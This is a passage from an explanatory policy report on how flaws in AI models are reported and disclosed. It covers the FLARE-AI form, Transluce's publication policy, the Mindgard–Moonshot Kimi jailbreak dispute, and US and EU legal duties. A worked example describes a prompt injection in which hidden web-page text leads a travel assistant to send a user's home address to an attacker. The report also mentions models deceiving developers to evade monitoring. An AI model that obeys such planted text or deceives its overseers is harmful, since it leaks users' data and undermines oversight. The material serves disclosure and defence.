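The third and most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including data providers, model developers, hosting services, app developers and government agencies. The public would learn of each flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the Center would set that delay and help handle requests for more time.

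The recipients would depend on the flaw. In Longpre's examples, a universal jailbreak might go to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the developer of Llama, while a report of data poisoning might also go to data providers and to products such as Cursor and Perplexity. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could automate this routing. Meta could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could subscribe to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

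With a working Center, a report about a downstream product could reach the company that trained the underlying model, and a report about the model could reach other products that use it. But Longpre and Appel acknowledge that companies often build models into products without the public's knowledge, which makes it difficult to list everyone who would benefit from a report. Their summary also doesn't give the Center the power to overrule a vendor, a power the 2024 panel had.

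*HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets, endorses a central hub and a "default to disclosure" approach. HackerOne, a bounty platform, helped write the proposal and runs disclosure programs as a business, so its support is better evidence of commercial interest than of whether a hub would work.

### What twelve existing systems collect

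FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to build the standard report and the routing. Longpre and colleagues began by comparing 12 reporting systems. Four belonged to developers (two to OpenAI and one each to Anthropic and Google). Three belonged to security organisations: CERT/CC, the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and MITRE, whose ATLAS project catalogues attacks on AI.

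The other five were more varied. AVID, AIID (the AI Incident Database) and AIAAIC are public collections of AI failures, while 0DIN is Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws. The last was a reporting framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Some countries use it internally, but it has no public form.

| System | Required fields | All fields | Allows anonymity | Shares or coordinates reports | Route to publication |
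|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI bounty | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
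| AIID | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three systems allow anonymous reports, while nine have a route to publication and eight share or coordinate reports with other organisations. The longest form has 53 fields and the shortest has seven. OpenAI's security bounty has a route to publication and a process for coordination, but its form for bad content has neither. The Anthropic row describes the disclosure program that the company has since closed to new reports.

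The survey and interviews pointed to five problems. First, many AI researchers didn't know the reporting channels existed. Some were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more were unaware of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Researchers were also unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish later.

People who found a channel then had to work out whether it would accept their flaw. Google, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its bounty program, and it sent reports of content violations elsewhere. Systems also use different categories for the same harm, so their records are hard to combine.

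The third problem was missing detail. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model's version and mode, how the user reached it, and sometimes the user's location because of local law. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text. These details matter a great deal for downstream flaws, because without them the developer may test the wrong version, see nothing unusual and close the report.

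Reports also tended to stay with whoever received them first. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors too. A reporter who wanted to alert everyone affected had to enter much the same information in one form after another. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

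The fifth problem was a lack of guidance on material that is illegal to possess or send. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on child sexual abuse material, although Google's bounty sent researchers to a separate process for reporting illegal content.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

Between June and August 2025, the team showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine came from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others came from coordinators, incident databases, safety groups and bounty platforms. There was no separate category for companies that build products on somebody else's model, a notable gap given how much FLARE-AI is meant to help with flaws that cross between companies.

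Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a thorough one. The team's compromise was to require six fields, offer up to 30, and show optional questions only when they are relevant. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the reporter answers yes to the third question, FLARE-AI stops the normal process and directs them to specialised authorities. Possessing or submitting the evidence can be a crime, so a well-meaning person who attached an image could break the law and pass illegal material on to everyone who received the report. Child safety experts had suggested letting people also file a sanitised report that would identify the affected model without including prompts or images. The finished form, as Longpre and colleagues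 describe it, blocks these reports entirely, so a developer would have to learn of the flaw some other way.

The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to an incident. The answers also determine which questions come next, so someone reporting a chatbot's bad medical advice doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods.

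The six required fields are an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and a timestamp. Contact details are optional. Reporters can also add steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence, statistics, a session identifier that helps the developer find the relevant logs, and any plans to publish. Once a reporter selects a system, the form displays links to policies that the behaviour might violate.

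Expert feedback changed much of the wording. The team renamed an early field from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded as though reporters were admitting to breaking the rules. The team also split severity into harm to an individual and harm to society, after researchers pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation can seem minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions.

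At the end, the reporter gets a file in JSON, a common format that software can read, or in JSON-LD, a version that also labels how the items relate to each other. FLARE-AI can convert the report into formats that organisations such as CERT/CC use. Based on the answers, it also suggests recipients, such as the developer of a tagged model. The reporter can send the report to any of them, or download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.

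### A worked example

Suppose a booking company offers a travel assistant built on another company's model. A tester hides an instruction on a web page, then asks the assistant to summarise the page from a test account. In 14 of 50 fresh sessions, the assistant obeys the hidden text and sends the account's home address to the tester's server. A report in the FLARE-AI style might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
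|---|---|
| Reporter identifier (required) | A pseudonym, with an email address for questions |
| System (required) | The travel assistant on the booking company's website; Model A, version unknown |
| Type of flaw (required) | Prompt injection; no harm yet, but an attacker could use it |
| Description (required) | Hidden text on a web page makes the assistant send the user's address to an outside server |
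| Impact (required) | Loss of privacy |
| Timestamp (required) | August 4, 2026, 14:10 UTC |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | The hidden text, the user's request and a new session for every run |
| Frequency (optional) | 14 of 50 runs (28%); 95% interval 17.5% to 41.7% |
| Publication plans (optional) | Not yet public; the tester intends to publish after 90 days |

The interval is there because another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result, and it works well for small samples. Its two ends are

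(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.28 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 17.5% to 41.7%. This is entirely below the 50% reproducibility that OpenAI's safety bounty requires for prompt injection, so the tester could be fairly confident that the report would not qualify.

If the attack had worked in 28 of the 50 runs, the observed rate would be 56%, but the interval would run from about 42.3% to 68.8%, so the sample couldn't show whether the true rate was above 50%. With 50 runs, the whole interval would fall below 50% only with 18 or fewer successes, and above 50% only with 32 or more. If the rate stayed at 56%, the tester would need roughly 270 runs to get the lower end above 50%.

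Under a bounty with a fixed threshold, this uncertainty could determine whether the tester gets paid. In a shared system, the tester can report the flaw along with its frequency, and each recipient can decide what to do about it, even if the frequency is below 50%. The booking company might stop the assistant from sending data to unknown servers, while the model's developer might train the model to ignore instructions in web pages.

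Routing could fail when the person reporting a flaw doesn't know which model a product uses. The tester in this example knew that the assistant used Model A, but many users of such a product would have to select "unknown", and FLARE-AI would then have no model tag to match to a developer. The report could still go to the booking company or a coordinator, but one of them would have to work out whose model was involved and forward the report.

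### Adoption, and what nobody has measured

FLARE-AI launched as a public demonstration on July 1, 2026. Its accompanying paper describes a system that can send one report to dozens of organisations, but Zhu and colleagues wrote at the launch that only a few had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the form produced a list of recipients and a file to download. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had advised on the design, but that is a much smaller commitment than accepting reports and acting on them.

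FLARE-AI's most substantial connection is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (companies that build AI into other products). They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. This comes fairly close to the proposed Disclosure Coordination Center, at least for security flaws.

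It's less clear what will happen to reports of flaws that aren't security flaws. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but the organizations that receive its reports still apply their own rules, and the survey lists CERT/CC's scope as vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI may thus accept a report of dangerous mental-health advice that CERT/CC doesn't handle. Even a security flaw may go unfixed after the report is delivered, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was fixed, as with the "Inception" jailbreak.

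Nobody has yet published evidence that FLARE-AI increases reporting or leads to more fixes. Longpre and colleagues list its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination as questions for future research. In their early user sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found. The sessions revealed confusing terms and missing options, which the team then corrected. This is useful evidence about whether experts can fill in the form, but not about whether people who would otherwise have kept quiet will use it, or what developers will do with the reports.

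More reports could also mean more junk. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* relays specialists' concerns that FLARE-AI will have to filter out irrelevant submissions and will need backing from bodies with enough authority to validate cases. During the consultation, security researchers similarly warned that people could flood the system with slight variations on one prompt, and they suggested software that groups reports by meaning. The team's list of major design changes doesn't include such software.

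Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, and that people could abuse the tools that distribute reports. FLARE-AI reduces the first risk by not storing reports centrally, but every recipient still gets a copy, so the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Notifying everyone may be the best way to get a universal jailbreak fixed, since it works on many models, but it may also be the easiest way for the jailbreak to leak.

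Small developers may also struggle to take part because, unlike large companies, they may have nobody to connect machine-readable reports to their internal systems. The team consulted mainly North American and European organisations, so the form may suit reporters and developers elsewhere less well.

FLARE-AI also has no route for making a flaw public, according to the team's own comparison. Under the 2025 proposal, the Center would have set a publication date. Reporters using FLARE-AI can state when they intend to publish, but they must decide for themselves what to do if a developer never answers.

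## The case for letting outside evaluators decide when to publish

When a developer never answers, Transluce, a nonprofit lab in San Francisco that tests AI systems, generally publishes serious security flaws within 60 days of reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated August 27, 2026, also covers flaws that the lab may publish without any warning.

Transluce gives developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is "reasonably likely to reduce harm". It also wants to stay free to publish research in good faith, and to strengthen developers' accountability and their incentives to fix flaws. On this view, notice is useful when the developer can repair the flaw before attackers learn of it, but developers have no general right to hear about flaws first. The prospect of publication gives them a reason to make the repair.

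OpenAI kept most jailbreaks out of its bounty because they aren't discrete bugs with a direct fix. Transluce makes much the same observation about model behaviour but concludes that if a developer can't fix a flaw during the notice period, there is less reason to make the public wait.

### Which flaws get advance notice

Transluce divides flaws into security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and pass a three-part test:

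- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could exploit it, gain meaningful help from it and cause concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible to implement.

The travel assistant that sends a user's home address to a stranger's server would probably meet Transluce's criteria. Nobody wants that behaviour, a thief could use the address, and the booking company could stop the assistant from contacting unknown servers. Transluce doesn't set a minimum success rate, so a flaw that can be triggered in 28% of attempts could qualify.

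Transluce generally tells the developer about such a vulnerability first. For publicly available systems, it will extend its 60-day limit only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem, so a developer can't gain time by staying silent. The limit falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's 90. If the flaw might affect other systems, Transluce may warn their developers too.

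Most of what Transluce finds in model behavior and safeguards belongs to the second class, behavioral flaws. These include sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), manipulation, hate speech, bad responses to people in a mental-health crisis, and the sexual grooming of minors. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm the public.

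Suppose a chatbot tends to agree with users' delusions. The developer may need months of research to change this, and an attacker gains little from knowing about it. Someone choosing a chatbot for a vulnerable relative would benefit from knowing right away, so there is a good case for publishing without giving the developer advance notice. The decision is harder for a chatbot that readily writes extremist propaganda, because a public report would warn customers but also tell propagandists which product to use.

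The boundary between the two classes is unclear for universal jailbreaks. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, along with other severe safeguard weaknesses related to biological or offensive cyber capabilities. But the third part of the test requires a feasible, specific fix, and people disagree about whether universal jailbreaks have one. Under a strict reading, a jailbreak that nobody can fix would move into the class with weaker rights to notice, even though it might be more dangerous than one that is easy to fix.

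An exception for information hazards lets Transluce avoid the worst result by withholding details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for producing dangerous biological material. It may tell the developer more than it tells the public. It can also skip advance notice for developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers, so these developers may first learn about a flaw from the news.

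### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's invitation to the forum's launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a collaborative network of independent evaluation organisations working in the public interest.

Under Requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during independent evaluations. A developer can then learn before an evaluation starts how the evaluator will handle what it finds. The standard also has requirements on the evaluator's independence, such as that the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts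 of interest.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out broader demands on September 18, 2026, in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Several AI companies had just called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control and be able to publish their findings and evidence. A company could request redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, but only through a time-limited process.

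The letter points to early adoption of AEF-1 by Transluce, METR (an evaluation group) and SecureBio (which works on biological risks). According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Transluce's head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the Forum. Transluce's adoption therefore isn't independent evidence of support.

### Mindgard and Moonshot AI

A dispute over Kimi, a family of models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows what can happen when a developer doesn't respond to a private report. In July 2026, Mindgard, a British firm that tests the security of AI systems, found that it could bypass the safeguards of two Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm. It told the BBC that the models would then discuss biological weapons and assassinations. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said they would also volunteer suggestions on other harmful subjects.

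Mindgard emailed Moonshot on July 27 and sent more information about a week later, according to *„Pagalbininkas“*, an article about the BBC's report in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. Mindgard published a blog post on September 12, 47 days after the first email. CERT/CC's standard period would have ended on September 10. Transluce would generally have published by September 25, and a 90-day deadline would have run to October 25.

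Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard. It welcomed outside contributions as central to making AI better and safer, but also defended its models, saying they refuse such requests at a high rate (Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*). Geekweek, a Polish technology site, attributes the refusal-rate claim to Moonshot's internal tests.

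Both companies' statements could be true. A model can refuse nearly every direct request for a weapon and still answer when someone uses a jailbreak. Moonshot's refusal rate would count against Mindgard's finding only if Moonshot had measured it with Mindgard's method.

Mindgard's evidence has limits too. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that Mindgard did not establish whether the models' answers would work in practice. Mindgard's statement that a jailbroken K2.6 could potentially let hackers run code and reach the internet is a claim about what might happen. The firm also sells security testing, so it benefits from attention to its findings.

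Garraghan defended going public by saying that Mindgard had told Moonshot first and had withheld the key details of the jailbreak. *פרצת אבטחה מסוכנת*, from the Israeli outlet ynet, adds that Moonshot criticised the decision to publish. The other four outlets don't mention this, so ynet may have misread the BBC's report.

If Mindgard's account is right, the case is good evidence that a private report can go unanswered for weeks and that press attention can change this. It is weaker evidence for publication in general. Mindgard's blog post doesn't seem to have gotten a reply, but a question from a large broadcaster did. Researchers who can't interest a journalist may have much less influence. The accounts also don't report a fix, so publicity is only known to have produced a conversation and an internal review.

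### What happened when software flaws became public

Software provides better evidence that disclosure makes vendors act. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to study how long vendors took to release patches. They estimated that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also responded faster to more severe vulnerabilities, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones.

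In a made-up example where an undisclosed flaw has a 4% chance of being patched in any given week, half of such flaws are patched within about 17 weeks. If disclosure raises the weekly chance to 10%, half are patched in less than seven weeks.

The study is observational, so the flaws that became public may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the result fits a simple explanation. Once a flaw is public, the vendor risks losing business and attackers may start to exploit it, so the vendor has more reason to fix it quickly.

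That incentive probably applies to AI developers too, since they also care about customers and bad press. But it is much less certain to lead to a fix. The software vendors in the study generally knew how to write a patch and had to decide how soon to do it. An AI developer under the same pressure may not know how to stop a jailbreak without making the model refuse many harmless requests.

Pressure could even encourage the wrong repair, since a developer can quickly block the exact wording in a news story and leave similar wordings unblocked. A study that counted such blocks as patches would find that publicity makes developers respond faster, without measuring whether it makes their models safer.

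Kimi's weights are public, so Moonshot can't repair the copies that others already have. Publicity might still help by warning companies that run those copies to add their own safeguards.

### Publishing a jailbreak that nobody has fixed

Attackers can read disclosures too. When the curl team published its cookie bug, a fixed version was already available. If an evaluator publishes a working jailbreak before there is a fix, anyone can use it immediately, and users can't protect themselves by installing an update. If the jailbreak helps someone make a weapon, the people at risk may not be users.

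The lack of a fix also makes it hard to say when an embargo, the period during which a finding stays private, should end. A software embargo naturally ends with the patch, but a jailbreak that still works on day 60 may be just as dangerous as it was on day 1. Publishing the method then would punish the developer for missing a deadline it might have had no way to meet, and much of the harm would fall on the public.

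Evaluators reply that they can announce a flaw without publishing how to exploit it. Mindgard did this, and Transluce's exception for information hazards allows it. In a piece that the UK's AI Security Institute summarises, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute similarly argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as insights into jailbreaks. The announcement can then have a fixed date, while the details of the exploit stay private as long as they are dangerous.

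This answers most, but not all, of the objection about attackers. Attackers who learn that a particular model has a general weakness still know where to spend their time. But if universal jailbreaks are as plentiful as Barton-Cooper and Gleave report, a determined attacker could find one without that help. Publishing one more would then add less danger than it seems to, though getting a developer to block one would also achieve less.

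Withholding the method also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check the claim. In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator said he was withholding a method that he claimed worked on all models. That claim is unverified, and Anthropic has disputed a separate claim he made about Claude Fable 5.

If Pliny's method works as he claimed, keeping it from the public denies attackers a very valuable tool, but it also leaves every developer exposed unless he shares the method with them privately. If it doesn't work, nobody can show that while he keeps it secret. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, is little help here because a lone jailbreaker needn't adopt it. A neutral tester could try the method on several models and publish only the success rates, which would give the public reliable evidence without giving attackers the prompts.

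Transluce tries to give developers specific, reproducible examples, but may hold back some of the attack strings (the exact text that triggers the flaw), even after publication. It can then test a claimed fix on examples the developer has never seen, which would help expose a developer that had only blocked the examples in the report.

The Forum's letter would put a time limit on redactions, even those made for security or public safety, but Transluce's exception for information hazards has no time limit. Transluce's approach is more sensible for a method that could help someone produce a pathogen, because the method would still be dangerous after a time limit ended.

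### Whether evaluators are free to decide

The argument for letting evaluators decide when to publish depends on them having less reason than developers to hide or delay bad news. Sometimes they don't, because they rely on developers for access to unreleased models and internal data. An evaluator who publishes an embarrassing flaw may not get access to the next model. NPR describes the relationship as a lopsided power dynamic with potential conflicts of interest.

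Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 does too little about such conflicts. He points out that its checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during an evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist still recorded no simultaneous employment. Someone hoping to be hired by a developer has a reason to give it more time before publishing.

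Investment by a competitor could push an evaluator to publish early, since the competitor could gain from early publication of the developer's flaws, while the developer could gain from delay. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, an AI research company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but Bak-Coleman notes that the rule against control by the developer under evaluation doesn't expressly cover control by a rival. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and nothing suggests that the investment has affected Goodfire's work.

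The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for protection against some of this pressure. It calls for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that evaluators can count on even when their findings are unflattering, and limits on companies' non-disclosure agreements, which can override an evaluator's own rules on when to publish. Transluce acknowledges that it may sign terms that prevent it from following its disclosure policy in return for privileged access, and promises in that case to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator working inside the company may therefore need its permission to mention a flaw that someone with only a public account could publish on day 60, even though the insider may know far more about it.

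## The case for making reporting and response a legal duty

An outside evaluator can publish a flaw but can't make the developer respond or fix the model. Bounties and shared systems such as FLARE-AI have the same limit, because developers decide which reports to accept. People who favour legal duties argue that this leaves too much to the goodwill of the company whose product the report criticises. Companies that want to hear about flaws will probably run a decent channel without a law, but the ones that most need outside reports may not want them. Many AI vendors still have no channel.

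### What companies did with a voluntary promise

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, including by setting up bug bounties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

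The September version, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), commits the companies to "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities in their AI systems", on the grounds that a robust reporting mechanism lets people find and fix problems quickly. But the companies didn't promise to fix anything or to answer reports by a deadline.

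*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two indicators concerned outside reporting: whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bug bounty covered AI systems. The companies averaged 34.4% on outside reporting, compared with 53% across all the indicators.

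Eight of the 16 companies scored zero. Each company could earn two points, so 34.4% is 11 of 32 possible points, which means three companies must have earned both points and five must have earned one.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept its promise privately. That is a weak excuse for a bounty, because outsiders can't use one they don't know exists. The scoring was also generous, because a company got the points for having a bounty even if nobody answered the reports. The study predates OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's current programs, so voluntary efforts have since improved at some companies.

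The results are good evidence that a public promise to the White House didn't get every company to open a channel. They don't show that a law would have worked better, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence yet for comparing voluntary and mandatory policies. Wang and colleagues partly blame the design of the commitments. The wording was so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 scores, and nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. The paper recommends precise, publicly verifiable commitments suited to each company's place in the supply chain.

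Another voluntary arrangement could help with flaws that affect several companies' models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities relevant to national security or public safety. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how the agreement is implemented and used are unclear. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often one company warns another about a jailbreak.

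### Duties about incidents and duties about flaws

A duty to report incidents begins after something has gone wrong and usually requires a company to inform a government authority. Once someone finds a fault, even one that hasn't hurt anyone, a duty to handle flaws can require a company to accept the report, answer it, repair the fault or tell another company that can repair it.

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, but nobody has yet used it to cause harm. Under a law that covers only incidents, the developer would not have to report it. A law on flaw handling could at least require the developer to read the researcher's message.

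Three US states have passed laws for developers of very large models. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The table compares the main reporting duties under these laws.

| Law | After an incident | For a flaw that has harmed nobody | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer tells the state within 15 days | Developer must publish a way to contact it | In force |
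| New York, RAISE Act | Developer tells the state within 72 hours | Developer must publish a way to contact it | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer tells the state within 72 hours | Developer must publish a way to contact it | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Organisation using the system tells its provider immediately; provider tells the authorities within 15 days | Organisation using the system tells its provider about certain risks and stops using it | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
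| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer tells the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Companies that build on the model can complain if they allege a breach of the Act | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Product maker gives an early warning within 24 hours | Product maker provides a contact address, repairs vulnerabilities and tells the maker of any faulty component | September 11, 2026 for incidents; December 11, 2027 for the rest |

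### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, an enormous amount. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that these developers must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
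- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, certain serious acts by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) uses the same thresholds.

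A developer that discovers an incident has 15 days to tell California, but only 72 hours to tell New York. The Senate's version of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also allows 72 hours, though the final law may differ in detail. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

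Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too. California's Office of Emergency Services already runs a confidential portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires New York to set up a similar channel, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same requirement in Illinois.

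These public channels are a poor way to get a model fixed. California and New York must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review reports from the public. California officials can send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency. SB 53 doesn't require them to send it to the developer, so anyone who wants the model fixed would be wise to contact the developer as well.

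The developer must publish "a mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with" it when it releases a new model. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same rule, as does the Senate version of the Illinois bill. This is the closest the state laws come to making developers accept flaw reports. The developer doesn't have to read the messages, answer them or change the model, so an ordinary contact form would probably be enough.

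SB 53 has a much stronger rule for some of a developer's own employees. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must give employees who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. The company must then update the employee monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response. An outside tester who reports the same danger has no right to an update. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

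Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which could include failing to report an incident or to publish a contact mechanism. But the law sets no penalty for ignoring an outsider's message. New York also counts failure to report an incident as a violation, but Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) rules out private lawsuits under the state's act, so a tester can't sue under it over an unanswered report.

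A developer could still make stronger promises enforceable. Under SB 53, large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its plan to answer outside reports of biological jailbreaks within ten days could face a penalty for breaking that promise. But the developer writes the plan, so it can avoid the penalty by promising less. Cattell and colleagues' model cards have the same weakness.

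Illinois adds an annual independent third-party audit, beginning in 2028 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the Senate's version, the audit covers compliance with the section that contains both the risk plan and the contact mechanism, so an auditor should notice if the mechanism is missing but wouldn't necessarily check whether anyone replies.

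### The EU AI Act

The AI Act uses some of these terms differently. Suppose a startup uses an OpenAI model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells the tool to an employer. The Act calls the employer the "deployer" and the startup the "provider" of the system, although others in the debate would usually call the startup the deployer. The Act treats such hiring tools as high-risk.

Article 26(5), as reproduced by SpringLex, applies if the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create certain risks, even if nobody has been harmed. The employer must then tell the startup or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the tool. This duty may not cover jailbreaks, because someone who jailbreaks a system is usually not following its instructions.

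If the employer identifies a serious incident, it has a separate duty to inform the startup immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to DLA Piper (2025), serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category could cover a hiring tool that is biased against women.

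According to *Reporting of serious incidents*, the startup must then report the incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that the tool caused or probably caused it, and within 15 days at the latest. Article 73(6), which DATUREX quotes, also requires the startup to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. This duty to respond begins only after a serious incident.

Neither article requires the startup to inform OpenAI. If the bias comes from the model, the startup might fix its own tool with a filter or different instructions while every other product built on the model keeps the same problem. A sensible startup would contact OpenAI anyway, but reporting would again depend on goodwill.

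According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the European Commission's draft guidance defines "immediately" as within 24 hours for the employer. Under the guidance, if the startup can't be reached or doesn't answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the employer. The report can then go ahead without the startup, but the employer also becomes responsible for investigating and correcting a tool that it may be unable to change and that uses a model whose weights it can't see.

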